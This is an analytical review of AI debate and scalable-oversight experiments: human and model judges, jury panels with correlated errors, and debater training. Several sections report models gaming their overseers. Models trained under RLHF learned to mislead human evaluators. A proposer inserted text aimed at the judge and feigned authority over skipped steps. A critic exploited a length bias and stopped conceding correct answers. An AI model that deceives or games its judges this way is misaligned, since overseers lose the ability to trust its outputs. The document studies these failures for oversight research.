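Khan, Hughes and colleagues also tested how accuracy changes as debaters become more persuasive. They made 20 debaters of different strength from four language models, mostly by having a debater write several versions of each argument and another model choose the most persuasive. The debaters then competed in a tournament judged by GPT-4 Turbo, and each received an Elo rating based on the results. Computing the ratings requires only the judge's verdicts, not the correct answers.

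Each debater then argued against a copy of itself about a different set of questions. The judge was more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings, seemingly because skill helped the side with the correct answer more than the other side. In the tournament, debaters had higher ratings when defending correct answers than false ones, and this difference was larger for the more persuasive debaters. The pattern also appeared with Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5 Turbo as judges. In consultancy, however, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate.

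All of these judges were models. The human results in the table come from debaters of a single strength, so they can't show a trend. The closest evidence on human judges comes from the New York experiments. Judges there were more accurate with human debaters than with GPT-4, a weaker debater, but less accurate with human consultants than with GPT-4 as the consultant. Both differences match the direction of the results for model judges. But each comparison covers only two levels of skill, and people and GPT-4 differ as debaters in more ways than skill. Of the four assumptions, the one about stronger debaters has the least evidence from human judges, although debate is meant for debaters far stronger than any in these experiments.

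### People with opposed beliefs about COVID-19

The story experiments used questions on which judges had no opinions. For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman and colleagues recruited 34 judges with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of the scientific consensus. The judges assessed 121 factual claims, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. Experts had checked the claims against journal articles. Each judge answered, then questioned either two copies of GPT-4o defending opposite answers or one copy defending a randomly chosen answer, and then answered again. There were 448 sessions of each kind.

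| Judges | Before and after debate | Before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% to 71.1% | 63.4% to 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% to 69.0% | 59.3% to 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% to 70.1% | 61.4% to 60.0% |

Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points among both mainstream judges and sceptics. Its lead over consultancy in final accuracy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 for sceptics, a difference that arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. The 4.7-point lead could be due to chance. The paper's summary describes both leads as improvements and says that debate helped mainstream judges most.

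The experiment is also a limited test of biased judges. Before seeing any arguments, sceptics were only 2 to 4 points less accurate than mainstream judges, so their general views had little effect on their answers to these claims. The results show that debate can help people who hold unorthodox views on a subject, but they are weaker evidence about whether it can correct errors that follow from those views.

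Consultancy did harm mainly because people deferred to the consultant. When the consultant argued against a judge's first answer, the judge changed sides about 60% of the time. Mainstream judges gave up 60% of their correct answers when a consultant argued for the wrong one. Judges therefore gave way more often than they resisted, although Rahman and colleagues write that disagreement often triggered resistance.

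The judges' confidence was also better calibrated after debate, with a Brier score of 0.231 compared with 0.335 after consultancy. A judge who always said 50% would score 0.25, so the judges did slightly better than that after debate and considerably worse after consultancy. These judges were overconfident, while the people who judged debates about hidden stories were underconfident.

The later conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds human verdicts on claims about climate change. It reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the COVID-19 and climate claims. The 10-point advantage was on the COVID-19 claims, so the advantage on climate was presumably smaller.

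### Models given personas

In their second study, Rahman and colleagues gave the COVID-19 debates to model judges. Some models had no special instructions, while others had a persona that combined a person's demographic profile with that person's type of belief about COVID-19. After debate, models with personas were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without personas.

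Rahman and colleagues conclude that models with personas could supervise advanced AI more reliably than people. This may be true on these claims, but supervising reliably is different from judging as people do. The persona was meant to make the model judge like a certain kind of person, but the model with the persona was 8 points more accurate than the people it imitated. The model without a persona was a better proxy for human accuracy.

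The two judges could have made different mistakes even though their accuracy was nearly the same, at 69.8% and 70.1%. If their errors were unrelated, they would agree on only about 58% of the claims. The claims came from published research, so the models may also have known some of the answers, while the people had to rely more on the debate.

### Debates about unfamiliar technologies

Carro and colleagues compared people and several models on more obscure subjects in October 2026. They chose ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and exascale computing, and wrote ten pairs of opposing statements about each. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement from a pair over three rounds, with at most 100 words per turn. Neither the judges nor the debaters had a source text, so the gap between them came from knowledge and ability.

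A typical pair of statements concerns American policy in the 1970s. The true statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which constrained an existing market. The false one is that the government paid for exploratory research but concluded that supersonic passenger flight was not viable. The debater defending the true statement cited Concorde, and the other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." A judge who has heard of Concorde will know which side to believe, but one who hasn't must decide whether the first debater made it up.

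Each person judged only one debate or consultancy. They first said whether they believed a general claim about the technology, such as that supersonic aircraft exist. The researchers used these answers to balance the sample between people who were right and wrong about the general claim. Each person then chose one of the two specific statements, read the arguments, and chose again.

| What people read | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Confidence before | Confidence after |
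|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58% | 68% |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57% | 73% |
| Debate, then a different question on the same technology | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 53% | 57% |

The gain after debate is statistically significant (p = 0.028 after correction for multiple tests). But the group scored below 50% before the debate, and its final score, 53 right out of 92, is not clearly better than guessing. A group that starts below chance through bad luck will tend to improve when it answers again, even if the debate doesn't help.

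Bad luck doesn't explain the whole improvement, though. People corrected 19 of their 54 wrong answers (35%) and abandoned only 4 of their 38 right ones (11%). If they had changed their minds at random, these rates would have been about equal. Debate therefore moved people towards the right answers, although they remained fairly inaccurate. People with mistaken general beliefs improved from 20% to 44% accuracy, and those with correct ones from 62% to 70%, but neither gain was significant alone.

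Carro and colleagues also suggest that the benefit carried over to related questions, because people who answered a different question after the debate did about as well as those who answered the same one. The confidence interval for the difference between the two groups runs from −15 to +13 points, too wide to show that they performed equally. The 58.4% was not significantly better than chance either.

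### Whether the models failed to benefit

The paper is titled *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. The table compares people with the five commercial models when the models had no assigned belief. All five models have since been superseded. Each model judged every debate twice, once with the arguments in each order.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
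|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 13 of 30 (43%) | 2 of 168 (1%) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 8 of 27 (30%) | 11 of 171 (6%) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 6 of 14 (43%) | 0 of 184 (0%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 10 of 16 (63%) | 11 of 180 (6%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 5 of 28 (18%) | 17 of 162 (10%) |

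Of the models, only GPT-5.2 gained significantly. People gained more percentage points than any of the models, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the models already had most of the answers right, which left them less room to improve, and Gemini 3 Flash could have gained at most 7 points. Together, the models corrected 42 of their 115 wrong answers (37%), about the same rate as people (35%).

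A judge's accuracy before a debate can determine whether the debate helps or harms. Suppose a judge corrects 35% of wrong answers and loses 11% of right ones, as the people did, but starts at 90% accuracy. Debate would add 3.5 points and remove about 9.5, leaving the judge at 84%. Such a judge gains from debate when starting below about 77% accuracy and loses when starting above it. But a judge who knows the answers should give up fewer right ones than a judge who was guessing, and four of the five models did give up a smaller share than people did. Claude Sonnet 4 gave them up at about the same rate as people, and its accuracy fell.

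Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the models had little room to improve, and suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge information the judge lacks. Their evidence supports this explanation better than it supports the claim in the paper's title.

Three small open models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, did worse. They started at 68% to 74% and all lost accuracy, although the loss was significant only for Gemma-3-4B, which fell to 47.5%. Much of the loss came from a preference for whichever argument came first. Llama-3.1-8B was right 83% of the time when the correct argument came first and 42% when it came second. These models seem unable to judge debates at all, so their results provide little evidence about more capable models.

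### False beliefs as instructions

To give the models more room to improve, Carro and colleagues assigned them beliefs. In a system prompt, which sets a model's instructions for a whole session, the researchers stated either the true or the false general claim about the technology and told the model to answer authentically from that perspective throughout. Starting accuracy then averaged about 50%, because models mostly chose the right statement if their assigned belief was true and the wrong one if it was false.

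| Judge | True belief, before and after debate | False belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 86% to 99% | 17% to 6% |
| GPT-4o | 90% to 95% | 18% to 27% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99% to 100% | 6% to 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% to 100% | 4% to 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91% to 93% | 13% to 8% |

Even in this condition, average accuracy rose significantly for two of the five models, GPT-4o (by 7 points) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (by 10 points).

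The low scores in the last column are also a poor measure of how models respond to debate. A person with a mistaken belief thinks it is true, but a model may answer from an assigned belief that contradicts its general knowledge, only because the prompt requires it. Under the final instructions, the judge had to use only the assigned belief and the arguments, not its general knowledge, but could change its view if the arguments were strong enough. A model may therefore have been following instructions whether it kept giving the wrong answer or switched.

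This may explain why GPT-5.2's accuracy rose when it was assigned a true belief and fell when it was assigned a false one. The researchers required each debater to argue in line with one of the two general claims, so the debate made it clearer which statement fitted the assigned belief. GPT-5.2 chose that statement about 85% of the time before the debate and 97% afterwards. It became better at playing its role, which is not evidence about whether debate can correct a real mistake. Carro and colleagues accept that conflicting instructions may account for some of their mixed results.

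### Debate directly against consultancy

Carro and colleagues also conclude that debate improves people's accuracy and consultancy does not, but that debate does not outperform consultancy for models. These conclusions are based on different comparisons. The researchers compared people's accuracy before and after each protocol, but they compared only final accuracy under the two protocols for Claude Sonnet 4, the one model that also judged consultancies.

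A significant gain in one condition and none in another doesn't show that the conditions differ, since the first result may fall just inside the threshold for significance and the second just outside it. Judged by the same standard as the model, people did not clearly do better after debate than after consultancy either. Their final accuracy was 57.6% after debate and 48.8% after consultancy, and a direct test of that difference, which the paper doesn't report, gives a p-value of about 0.3. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy was 78.9% after debate and 76.6% after consultancy, a difference that was also not significant.

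The changes in accuracy favour debate more, because people gained 16 points with debate and lost 2.5 with consultancy (p ≈ 0.03, uncorrected for multiple tests). However, the debate group started 10 points lower, so some of its gain may reflect bad luck with its first answers. The next table is more informative because it separates people who started out right from those who started out wrong. It covers both studies and uses rates calculated from the published figures.

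| Judge | Right answers kept (debate, consultancy) | Wrong answers corrected (debate, consultancy) |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream judges of COVID-19 claims, Rahman and colleagues | 87%, 64% | 43%, 42% |
| People judging unfamiliar technologies, Carro and colleagues | 89%, 56% | 35%, 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 on the same technologies | 90%, 86% | 18%, 23% |

In both human samples, people corrected their mistakes about as often after consultancy as after debate, but they kept more of their right answers after debate. A lone consultant who was wrong often talked people out of a correct answer, and an opponent usually prevented this. Neither study set out to test this pattern, and sceptical judges of the COVID-19 claims showed no clear difference between the protocols. But the figures for the other judges were very similar in two independent experiments with different subjects and debaters.

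An experiment with only Claude Sonnet 4 would not have shown this effect. Claude kept most of its right answers even after consultancy, probably because it could already answer the questions without help. A consultant moved it much more when it was assigned a belief and told to ignore its general knowledge. Its accuracy then fell from 92% to 75% with a true belief and rose from 11% to 21% with a false one.

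In the hidden-story experiments, by contrast, the model judges could not know the answers beforehand, and their results overstated the value of having an opponent. Results from model judges can therefore overstate or understate debate's advantage for human judges, depending partly on how much the models already know about the questions. Experimenters can check for this by asking both human and model judges to answer before they read any arguments.

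### Training a model to judge like a person

In 2024, Google DeepMind's safety team said it was training its model judges to be better proxies for human judges. A team member explained that model judges allowed faster research, but that the team expected to use people when aligning a model in practice and would want much more validation before using model judges instead. The team does not appear to have published results of this training. In their 2026 paper on debate training, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues assessed a model judge against known answers to mathematics problems.

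Khan, Hughes and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 transcripts from the New York experiments. It became more accurate when trained to give the correct answer, but less accurate when trained to imitate the human judges' written reasoning. They did not report whether either version agreed more with people, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can learn to predict human verdicts on debates.

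Carro and colleagues already have some of the data needed to investigate this. To analyze voting, they formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate, and their models judged debates about the same statements. They do not report whether people and models agreed on individual debates, but the method in *AltRA-Test* could measure this if both judged the same transcripts.

Testing all four assumptions would take a larger experiment, in which several people judged each debate and the debaters varied in strength. Having three people judge each of 100 questions under two protocols, with three strengths of debater, would require 1,800 human verdicts, or about 330 hours at the 11 minutes per session that Rahman and colleagues report. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of judges' time in 2024, so 330 hours is within the range that researchers have already spent.

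## Panels of judges and why adding members often fails to help

In the experiments so far, a single judge usually decided each debate. Courts often give hard cases to a jury, and in 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed why a group can be more accurate than one person. Suppose three judges are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right if all three are right (0.6³ = 0.216) or exactly two are (3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432), so it is right about 65% of the time. With seven judges, the majority is right about 71% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as the panel grows.

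Adding judges makes a majority vote less accurate on questions where most judges believe the false answer. If each judge is independently right 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35% of the time and a majority of seven 29%.

### What shared errors do to a vote

If every judge falls for the same argument, seven votes contain no more information than one. Yang and colleagues measured how close model judges come to this. They had one model judge the same pair of answers several times, with enough randomness for its verdicts to vary, and took the majority verdict.

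To predict a panel's accuracy, they let the chance of a correct vote differ between questions. On a given question, each vote is right with probability $q$, and $q$ follows a beta distribution with parameters

$$\alpha=ps,\qquad \beta=(1-p)s,\qquad s=\frac{1}{\rho}-1$$

Here $p$ is the judge's average accuracy and $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors of two votes. If $\rho$ is near 0, $q$ is close to $p$ on every question, which is Condorcet's case. If $\rho$ is near 1, $q$ is almost always near 0 or 1, so the votes are nearly all right or nearly all wrong. The panel's accuracy is the probability that more than half of its $K$ votes are right:

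$$\sum_{k>K/2}\binom{K}{k}\frac{B(k+\alpha,\;K-k+\beta)}{B(\alpha,\beta)}$$

where $B$ is the beta function. For judges who are each right 60% of the time, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation between errors | Three judges | Seven judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 64.8% | 71.0% |
| 0.1 | 63.5% | 66.9% |
| 0.25 | 62.2% | 63.6% |
| 0.7 | 60.3% | 60.4% |

On LLMBar, a set of answer pairs designed to tempt judges into choosing the worse answer, Yang and colleagues measured correlations of 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models. Qwen3-1.7B was right 46.3% of the time with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five. Five independent votes would have lowered its accuracy to about 43%, because its single votes were wrong more often than right.

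Predictions that assumed the judges' errors were independent were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points, while predictions corrected for correlation were typically off by less than 1. Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation from the same votes, which makes the close fit less impressive. It still shows that shared errors are enough to explain why the panels gained so little.

To reduce shared errors, Yang and colleagues tried panels that combined models from several families, but these also scored below the independence prediction. All the judges read the same prompt, so the experiment can't show whether the prompt or similar training caused the shared errors.

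### Panels against their best member

A panel of judges is useful only if it beats its best member judging alone. *SLMJury* (2026) tested this with small models deciding whether answers were correct. It formed all ten possible panels of three from the five most accurate judges. The panels' accuracy ranged from 88.82% to 89.61%, while the best single judge, Phi-4, scored 89.55% with a third of the computation. When the judges debated each other, the group never beat its strongest member.

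The paper gives a formula for how much a panel's average error varies by chance. If each judge has an error rate of $\varepsilon$, the variance is

$$\frac{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}{K}\,\big[1+(K-1)\rho\big]$$

With a correlation of 0.7, seven judges reduce the variance only as much as 1.3 independent judges would.

Judges with quite different designs can make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two "decision models", which are classifiers that return a probability for each permitted answer and write no reasoning. All of the models used written criteria to judge texts that human raters had also judged.

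Rao and Callison-Burch examined the 84 most confident errors that one decision model, Jev, made on criteria with graded levels. The language models repeated Jev's wrong answer in 96.0% of their verdicts on these items, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For the other decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. Some of the shared errors may be mistakes in the labels, since the human raters had disagreed on 62 of the 72 Jev errors where several people had rated the item.

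When the judges' verdicts were pooled into juries, the median jury was never significantly more accurate than the most accurate judge, even when the language models reasoned for longer or came from a more expensive tier. A jury can outvote its best member when that member is right, so it does better than that member only if the others correct more of the member's errors than they introduce.

Some panels do slightly better than single judges. Jury-on-Demand, a system described in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), scored 0.48 overall for ratings of completeness, compared with 0.46 for the best single judges. But on one dataset, TL;DR, it scored 0.38, below the best single judge's 0.43.

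### People who vote after a debate

Carro and colleagues tested panels on their debates about unfamiliar technologies, using both people and models as judges. To see how voting would have worked, they combined people's individual verdicts in 72 groups of three. A weighted vote gave more weight to judges who reported more confidence. The votes included those of people who later discussed the debate with one to three other participants and a neutral coordinator, then gave a final verdict. In a separate condition, people discussed the debate with two models, each defending one of the answers.

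| What people did | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | n/a |
| Weighted vote | 45.8% | 65.3% | n/a |
| Discussion with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Discussion with two models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |

The gains in the two voting rows are statistically significant (p = 0.028), but they include the effect of the debate because they compare each group's vote before the debate with its vote afterward. In the pooled data, individuals were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so plain voting added about 1 point to individual accuracy and weighted voting about 4. Condorcet's formula predicts that a majority vote of three independent judges, each right 61.3% of the time, would be right 67% of the time. With only 72 groups, the results are compatible with both that prediction and no benefit from voting.

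Weighting by confidence makes sense if confident judges are right more often, as these human judges were. Verdicts given with at least 75% confidence were correct 74.0% of the time. Raising the threshold to 85% left only 27.6% of the verdicts and barely improved their accuracy, to 75.0%, so the most confident judges were still overconfident.

When people discussed among themselves for 3 to 10 minutes, accuracy barely changed. After discussion with the models, accuracy rose slightly, but the rise could easily be due to chance.

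### Model panels with a planned majority

Carro and colleagues gave each model judge a true or false general belief about the technology, as in their single-judge experiments. Each panel had three or seven members, and one belief had a majority of one. Every debate went to one panel with a true-belief majority and another with a false-belief majority. In the basic version, all members were copies of Claude Sonnet 4.

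No form of voting significantly improved these panels. With three judges, a plain vote was right 50.5% of the time before the debate and 53.8% after it, while the accuracy of a weighted vote rose from 52.5% to 55.3%. Expanding the panel to seven judges did not significantly change final accuracy.

The design made large gains from a plain vote almost impossible. In a similar set of three-judge panels, judges with the true belief were right 97.1% of the time after the debate, while those with the false belief were right 3.9% of the time. If their votes were otherwise independent, the majority would be right in about 95% of panels with a true-belief majority and 7% of panels with a false-belief majority, or 51% overall. The experiment confirms that voting doesn't correct a mistake most members share, but it can't show how often members of an ordinary panel would share one.

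### Discussion and conformity

The effect of discussion depended on who was on the panel and whether the members had to agree.

| Model panel | Before discussion | After discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies, forced to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% |
| Three copies, free to disagree | 50.5% | 50.0% |
| Seven copies, free to disagree | 50.9% | 48.1% |
| Seven diverse judges, free to disagree | 58.3% | 64.3% |

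Only the first and last changes are statistically significant. When panels of three copies of the same judge were free to disagree, judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer 25.1% of the time, and those in the majority 8.2% of the time. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answer 53.8% of the time and majority judges 5.1%. Carro and colleagues call this conformity.

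Conformity has little effect on average accuracy when half the majorities are right, because it corrects some judges and misleads others. In the three-judge panels that were free to disagree, discussion lowered accuracy from 97.1% to 84.7% among judges with the true belief and raised it from 3.9% to 15.3% among judges with the false belief.

The harm from forced agreement came from panels where most judges had the true belief. The accuracy of these panels fell from 92.6% to 81.9%. Conformity can't explain this drop, because the panels would have stayed right if everyone had joined the majority. The overall figures imply that panels with a false-belief majority hardly changed, so a lone judge with the false belief seems to have persuaded the others more often than a lone judge with the true belief did.

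Minority judges who were free to disagree showed a similar pattern:

| Panel | True-belief minority gave up the right answer | False-belief minority adopted it |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three diverse judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven diverse judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

Carro and colleagues suggest that false positions may be more persuasive when the judges are copies of one model, which would challenge the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie. However, the evidence is uneven. For panels of three copies, a confidence-adjusted comparison was not significant (p = 0.22). With diverse judges, the pattern reversed, but the reversal was significant only for panels of seven (p < 0.001), not for panels of three (p = 0.21). Carro and colleagues also acknowledge that judges may have held on to assigned false beliefs more firmly than to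 true ones, so their behaviour may not reflect the quality of the arguments.

The benefit of diversity is also hard to interpret because the diverse panels used five different models and gave the judges different demographic profiles, and either could have caused the improvement. These panels were also more accurate before the debate, possibly because some of the models followed their assigned beliefs less closely and had more correct knowledge to share. Carro and colleagues didn't test voting in diverse panels, so the experiment can't show whether those judges needed discussion to improve.

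### Panels as a defence against judge hacking

Researchers also hope panels will prevent *judge hacking*, in which a debater who is wrong wins because of the judge's errors. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes systematic human error as a weak point of debate. It considers recursive protocols, which split a large question into a tree of smaller ones and consult a person only at the ends of the branches. If people reliably get certain small questions wrong, a dishonest debater can try to steer the debate towards one of them.

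According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, 2026) shows that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argues on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce the risk.

Suppose a judge gets 1% of small claims wrong, and a dishonest debater can choose among 200 claims to argue from. The chance that at least one of them would fool the judge is 87%. A majority of three judges with independent errors is wrong on only 0.03% of claims, which cuts the debater's chance to 6%. But if the judges' errors have a correlation of 0.7, as the MiniMax votes did, the chance is still 85% under the beta-binomial formula.

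The argument for juries therefore depends on judges having different weaknesses. Voudouris and colleagues predict that larger panels won't help when the judges share a bias, which fits the results for copies of Claude. The correlation of 0.7 comes from repeated votes by one model, so a mixed panel might do better. But the results from Yang and colleagues and from Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that choosing models from different companies is not enough. Human judges might have less similar weaknesses, but the experiment with 72 groups is too small to show whether they do.

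Their paper also examines how closely judges' confidence must match their accuracy. Weighting votes by confidence gave the highest accuracy for people, but it might be riskier with models. Jev's errors were most likely to match those of the language models when Jev was most confident, so this weighting could give shared mistakes more influence.

Other voting rules protect against more specific failures, such as one bad score distorting the panel's average. If four judges score an answer 6, 7, 7 and 8, and a fifth malfunctions and returns 100, the average is 25.6 but the median is still 7. *RoPoLL* proves that one corrupted judge can distort a plain average without limit, and proposes a robust method that tolerates corruption in up to half the panel. This helps if a debater's argument makes one judge fail, but not if it makes most of them fail.

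AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Bias*, from a centre at the National University of Singapore, recommends a minority veto for judges that approve nearly everything. The panel then treats an output as suspect if even a few members object. Suppose three independent judges each accept 30% of wrong answers and reject 10% of correct ones. A majority vote accepts 22% of wrong answers and rejects 3% of correct ones. Letting any one member veto an answer lowers the share of wrong answers accepted to 3% but raises the share of correct answers rejected to 27%. The veto suits cases where a false acceptance does much more harm than a false rejection, but like a majority vote, it fails if all the judges miss the same flaw.

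In the experiments by Carro and colleagues, the debaters defended assigned statements and could not search for claims that a panel would get wrong. Voudouris and colleagues consider robustness to that kind of search crucial. A panel's average accuracy on assigned statements is a poor guide to this robustness, because a debater who can choose the claim needs to find only one that fools the majority.

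## What happens when debaters are trained to win the judge's approval

When a debater is rewarded according to the judge's verdicts, training leads it to give more of every kind of answer the judge approves, including any rare kind the judge approves by mistake. The debater can therefore find claims the judge gets wrong without deliberately looking for them.

Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and the judge accepts 90% of the correct ones. Nearly all the rest are ordinary wrong answers, and the judge accepts 10% of those. But one answer in a thousand is wrong in a way that the judge always accepts. Someone who tested the judge on 100 answers would probably see none of these and would conclude that the judge is right about 90% of the time. In a rough model of training, each round multiplies the share of each kind of answer by the judge's acceptance rate for it, then rescales the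 shares to total 100%.

| Rounds of training | Correct answers | Wrong answers the judge always accepts | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.1% | 0.50 |
| 5 | 99.7% | 0.3% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 98.4% | 1.6% | 0.90 |
| 59 | 50% | 50% | 0.95 |
| 100 | 1.3% | 98.7% | 1.00 |

The judge's standards stay the same throughout training. Training first removes the wrong answers that don't fool the judge, so accuracy rises. The wrong answers that remain do fool the judge, and they get slightly more reward than correct answers. Further training therefore favors them, and accuracy collapses while the reward keeps rising.

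In experiments with small models, *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) found that the first weakness a model exploited was the one with the highest product of two rates: how often the untrained model produced that kind of answer, and how often the judge wrongly accepted it.

### More approval from people without more accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) gave an early demonstration with human evaluators in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained one small model to answer questions about long passages and another to write programs. Having people judge every answer would have cost too much, so they automated the rewards. A model that predicted human verdicts or preferences scored the answers about passages. Two simple tests scored the programs, because the evaluators mostly checked programs with simple tests of their own.

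People then judged answers from before and after training. Thirty-five people judged answers to the passage questions, with access to the passage and three minutes per question. Ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each.

| Task and source of reward | Rise in human approval | Wrong answers people approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Passages, predicted verdicts on similar questions | 6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% |
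| Passages, predicted general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The model's answers became hardly any more accurate. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions it got wrong can't explain the increase. When Wen and colleagues based the reward on the true answers instead, the model's mistakes misled people far less often, so the original reward caused the problem, not training itself.

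A stand-in for human evaluators supplied the rewards during training, so the experiment shows that ways of fooling a stand-in can also fool people, at least when its verdicts closely match theirs. For programs, the stand-in's verdicts correlated with a person's at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people. The human evaluators also had little time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), and nobody pointed out the model's errors to them.

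### Training with and without a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested whether a critic could prevent judge hacking. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems similar to those in a school competition. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a weaker model that they froze, so it couldn't learn from its mistakes. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results.

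The proposer and the critic each reason privately before writing what the judge will read. The judge gives eight verdicts on the final answer, and each debater's reward is the share of verdicts in its favour. If six favour the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25. One model plays both roles, and about half of each training batch trains it as a proposer and half as a critic. The baseline has no critic, and the judge reads only the problem and the solution.

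The critic exists only to improve the training signal. In a blog post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues explain that developers would keep only the proposer's first answer when using the model. The researchers compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts, and accept that the critic may lie as long as the proposer's answers become more accurate.

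A rising reward can mean that the answers are improving or that the proposer is fooling the judge. The researchers use the judge's Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) to tell these apart. Suppose the proposer always answers 70 of 100 problems correctly:

| Stage | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Proposer's reward | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any hacking | 63 of 70 | 6 of 30 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
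| Proposer fools the judge | 68 of 70 | 24 of 30 | 0.92 | 0.29 |
| Critic fools the judge | 20 of 70 | 2 of 30 | 0.22 | 0.24 |

The MCC falls whichever side is exploiting the judge, while the proposer's reward rises if the proposer is doing it and falls if the opponent is. But a falling MCC doesn't prove that the answers are getting worse. In the rough model of training above, it drops from 0.80 to about 0 in the first five rounds, as accuracy reaches its peak, because the only wrong answers left are those the judge can't recognize. It is better to treat the drop as an early warning and check it against accuracy.

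In the baseline, the reward kept rising while the MCC fell, and accuracy rose briefly before declining. The proposer learned to include text aimed at the judge instead of the problem, and to sound authoritative where it had skipped steps. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, although the judge had not changed.

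With a critic, the MCC stayed stable for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. Peak accuracy on problems held back from training was also slightly higher.

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge without a critic | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Training on the true answers shows roughly how well the model could do with a perfect judge. The *performance gap recovered* is the share of the distance between the baseline and this ceiling that debate covers:

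$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

This percentage is uncertain. The ceiling comes from a single training run, and if it were one point higher or lower, the percentage would be 37% or 57%, respectively. The debate figure pools four runs with different limits or instructions for the critic, and the baseline figure pools three. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent.

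They consider the stability more important than the two extra points, which seems right because finding the peak requires knowing the correct answers. A developer without those answers couldn't tell when to stop training, and a baseline model trained too long would lose much of what it had gained.

Part of the stability may come from slower training. The researchers cut the learning rate for debate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained the proposer's solutions. After the same number of steps, the proposer had therefore been optimized less than in the baseline. Running the baseline at the same lower learning rate would show how much this matters. Slower training alone would not obviously explain the higher peak.

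Judge hacking also seems to carry over to new problems more easily than mathematical skill does. When the researchers used only a fifth of the training problems, the model trained on true answers did much worse on new problems than on familiar ones. The models trained on the judge's verdicts had a smaller gap in reward. This is probably because a judge makes similar mistakes on many problems, while each problem needs its own mathematics. Training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could therefore teach a model to fool it on the others.

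### Why the critic needed a word limit

In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic's arguments grew longer until the critic won on almost every problem. The judge preferred longer arguments, as other model judges do, and the critic learned to exploit this. Kenton and colleagues report that the proposer's accuracy then collapsed. A judge that rejects every solution gives correct and wrong ones the same reward of 0, so the proposer can't learn anything from the reward.

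The critic has an advantage because it speaks second and can adapt its argument to the solution, while the proposer has to write a solution that will withstand whatever the critic says. The reward also gives the critic no reason to concede. In most runs, the critic had instructions to be honest and to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often followed these instructions. By the end it rarely conceded, and critics instructed to attack the solution behaved the same way.

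Kenton, Janzer and colleagues therefore limited critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced the critic's reward in proportion to any excess. The limit applied only to the critique shown to the judge, not to the critic's private reasoning or the proposer's solution. Under this limit, the critic mostly pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped or quibbled about the problem's wording, which seldom won a majority of the eight verdicts.

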